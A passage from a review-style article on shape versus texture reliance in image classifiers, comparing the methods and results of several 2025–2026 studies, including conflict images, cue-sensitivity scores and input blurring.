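Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, then calculated how well these features separated the 16 categories:

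J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories).

Their Semantic Degradation Index is 1 − J(altered)/J(original). For example, if J is 3 for the original photographs and 1.8 after blurring, the index is 0.4. They blurred images by varying amounts to weaken texture and warped them by varying amounts to weaken shape, then compared alterations that had similar index values.

All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

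Jiang and colleagues matched the damage but also changed the alterations, so the matching does not account for all of the reversal. They replaced shuffling with warping, which adds no edges, and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which damages outlines more. Some of the accuracy lost under blur may therefore be due to lost shape.

The common scale is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 components to only 800 photographs, and measured the original separation on the same photographs. The categories will look well separated partly because of that fit, and blur and warping may disturb the fit to different degrees. Also, two alterations that damage hand-designed features equally may not equally damage the features a network could use.

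Neither study settles whether standard convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture. Their comparisons between networks are more reliable, because every network was tested on the same altered images. In both studies, vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the older convolutional networks.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also compared three kinds of image, using five datasets of each kind and ResNet-50 for all of them. Because the datasets had different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant accuracy on unaltered images.

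For networks trained on photographs of objects, shuffling did the most harm, while the bilateral filter and the removal of colour did little. For medical images, removing colour usually did the most harm, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture than the others did, and also relied on colour. Fields and residential areas have distinctive surfaces but often no characteristic outline.

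Pretraining on ImageNet changed these patterns somewhat. Satellite networks then lost up to 7% more from shuffling and up to 20% less from removing texture or colour. The features a network uses therefore depend on its earlier training as well as on the final task.

Reliance also varies between ImageNet classes. On average across all 1,000 classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. It lost more accuracy without local shape than without texture in 88% of the classes, but it relied unusually little on local shape for some, such as zebras, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls.

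The 62% is well below the 80% for the 16 broad categories. Telling one breed of dog from another probably requires more texture than telling a dog from a car. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the 800 photographs in the first experiment with high confidence, so they may have contained more cues than were needed to classify them.

### Recognising each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues also compared shape with texture, but without combining them in one image. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs of each.

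For the shape classes, they separated the object from its background, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them, which removed the outline. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 46% on shapes and 63% on textures, compared with 4% and 21% on the original conflict images when the networks could choose any ImageNet class.

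The study also replaced the usual shape-bias score, which is 0.8 both for a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right and for one that gets ten times as many of each. Kim and colleagues instead measure sensitivity to each cue separately. If the right class has rank r_i in a network's list of guesses for image i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i,

where N is the number of images. If the right class comes first, second, fourth and twentieth on four images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05)/4 = 0.45. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.25, with no credit for the near misses.

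Four versions of ResNet-50 show how much this changes the picture. "Share for shape" is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities:

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Share for shape | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Recipe "V2" | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.725 | 0.514 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
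| Adversarial, Euclidean attack of size 5 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias on conflict images because it rarely gives the texture answer, but it is the worst of the four at recognising shapes. The V2 network recognises both cues much better than the standard one does, which neither ratio shows.

Among 32 ResNet-50s, ImageNet accuracy rose with sensitivity to shape and with sensitivity to texture. The same was true among versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and of DINOv2, when Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features. Networks with good in-distribution accuracy thus seem to use both cues. This result casts doubt on the negative correlation between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy in the 48-model study, which included many adversarially trained networks.

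The pattern didn't hold across convolutional architectures. ImageNet accuracy was 64.2% for a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches, 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 78.3% for ResNet-152. Across the same three networks, shape sensitivity rose from 0.24 to 0.56 and 0.64, but texture sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.57 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues suggest that networks whose units cover more of the image gain sensitivity to shape at the expense of texture.

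OpenCLIP used both shape and texture but relied more on shape. All three versions had a statistically significant preference for shape on the new images, but only one did on the original conflict images.

Sensitivity measures whether a cue is enough for recognition by itself, which differs from both preference and reliance. A network might recognise an hourglass from its outline alone yet still use the sand and glass in a photograph. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture, so a difference between the scores could come from the classes rather than the cues.

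Kim and colleagues tested their method by checking whether it gave the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after training on stylised images. This check is partly circular because the effect of such training is part of the dispute. When they used classes in which no single cue dominates, the expected preferences were no longer significant.

### Is the preference built into convolution?

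Kayyam (2026) defended a stronger form of the texture hypothesis in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Convolutional networks combine small neighbourhoods of pixels, and pooling (summarising neighbouring outputs) discards exact positions. Kayyam argues that this design makes the networks favour texture, and that more data or augmentation won't change that. In the abstract, Kayyam adds that apparent evidence that networks use shape usually reflects their use of local fragments rather than an object's overall structure. If so, the reliance on local shape that Burgert and colleagues found doesn't contradict the texture hypothesis.

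Kayyam tested the idea with images of 28 × 28 pixels. In training, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either cue was enough to solve the task. The objects varied in size and position. Kayyam trained each kind of network ten times on 5,000 images, without augmentation, then tested it on four sets:

- **Both cues:** the same combinations as in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect.
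- **Conflict:** squares with dots and circles with stripes. Accuracy at naming the shape collapsed because predictions followed the texture.
- **Texture only:** stripes or dots across the whole image.
- **Shape only:** a plain square or circle. Accuracy was lower than with texture only.

The preference test and the two single-cue tests therefore agreed here. The texture in the conflict images covered only the object, which avoids one of Burgert's objections. But two shapes and two textures can't represent ImageNet. Stripes and dots are very easy to tell apart, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture on a different set of artificial images. The texture-only images also contained more texture than the training images.

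Kayyam's comparison of architectures included a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution, and a vision transformer. Texture-only accuracy was consistently higher than shape-only accuracy across the models, so convolution can't be the only cause of the gap. The models may have relied more on texture because it was the easier cue.

A convolutional network that keeps only its strongest activations used shape more, which supports the claim that architecture matters, but the improvement disappeared on textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing. Kayyam also recommends capsule networks, which represent how parts fit into wholes. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* had already tested several on conflict images and, contrary to expectations, found no consistent advantage for shape.

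The strongest evidence against a fixed architectural preference for texture is how much training can change that preference. Lu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 0.90 by changing how its training images developed over time. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, so the texture bias returns under distribution shift. The experiment with squares and circles didn't test this because it used only one training method.

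*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests a separate question, whether any of these networks use global shape. It uses pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so losing its sensitivity to texture can't raise its score. There are nine categories, so guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

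Among 86 models, training on stylised images and adversarial training raised shape bias but barely changed this score. Of two transformers with the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, one trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which learned from images and captions much as CLIP did, scored 77.8%. Training therefore matters a great deal for global shape, at least in transformers. Some of the difference may arise because the test images look like paintings, and SigLIP may have seen similar images in its training data, which came from the web.

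### Changing shape bias without changing the network

Shape bias can change even when every weight stays the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked why Imagen, an image generator, had a shape bias of 0.99 when other researchers used it as a classifier. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

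Wolff and colleagues applied the same reduction, or a blur, to the images they gave a large OpenCLIP model. They didn't retrain it. Accuracy under shift is the average over 17 sets of altered images, including noisy photographs, silhouettes and sketches:

| | Shape bias | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, unaltered input | 0.60 | 78% |
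| OpenCLIP, input shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred input | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring the input images gave OpenCLIP the same shape bias as people but lowered its accuracy under distribution shift by six points. The blur removed much of the texture, so the network classified fewer images by texture when shape and texture conflicted, without having learned anything new about shape. A ResNet-101 also reached a shape bias of 0.80 when Wolff and colleagues blurred its input.

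A shape-bias score therefore describes a network together with the images it receives, including their resolution and sharpness. This complicates comparisons with people, because the eye and the early stages of vision filter out fine detail, particularly when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's mistakes were most like people's when its images were blurred in a way close to this natural filtering. Part of the gap in shape bias between people and networks may therefore come from how much detail reaches the later stages of processing, rather than from how those stages weigh shape and texture.

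In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to generate images affects shape bias. They varied the balance between training networks to classify images and training them to generate images, while keeping the architecture and data fixed. Shape bias was closest to the human level at an intermediate balance. They could also increase shape bias without retraining, by adjusting each test image so that the network assigned it a higher probability.

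### Which studies tested distribution shift

Most of the dispute is about which cues networks use on images from familiar classes, rather than about robustness to new kinds of images:

| Study | What its main test measures | Evidence about distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | Reliance: accuracy lost when a cue is weaker | Only the filtered and shuffled images |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reliance, at similar estimated damage | Only the blurred and warped images |
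| Kim and colleagues | Recognition from one cue alone | None beyond the cue images; compared with ordinary accuracy |
| Kayyam | Preference and recognition from one cue | Only the artificial cue images |
| Doshi and colleagues | Recognition from global arrangement | Correlation with robustness to noise |
| Wolff and colleagues | Preference, before and after blurring | Accuracy on 17 sets of altered images |

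A filtered or shuffled photograph is a synthetic distribution shift. When ResNet-50 loses accuracy on it, the cause may be the missing cue or the unfamiliar kind of image. The second effect can be large, since training on low-pass images removed most of the extra errors in Jo and Bengio's experiment. Reliance measured this way is a property of a particular trained network and doesn't show how much information the cue carries.

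Doshi and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising global arrangement were also more robust to noise and relied less on backgrounds. This correlation is more relevant to robustness than one with ImageNet accuracy, but the models also differed in training data and architecture. Wolff and colleagues changed only the input, so their result is a cleaner counterexample to the idea that a higher shape bias means better accuracy under shift.

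Some later papers report more than one measure. *The Shape of Events* (2026) used both conflict images and shuffled patches, and described its result as a shift in preference towards shape rather than a reduction in reliance on texture. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) sets out a protocol for measuring accuracy on images with matching cues, with conflicting cues and with one cue weakened.

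Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, still used conflict images to study texture, but also tested natural shifts directly. They trained networks on small ImageNet images, also training them to give similar representations to classes with similar written descriptions. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.6% on ordinary test images. It also rose under two distribution shifts, from 10.6% to 15.0% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and from 1.9% to 2.9% on ImageNet-A. These results don't identify which visual features were responsible for the gains.
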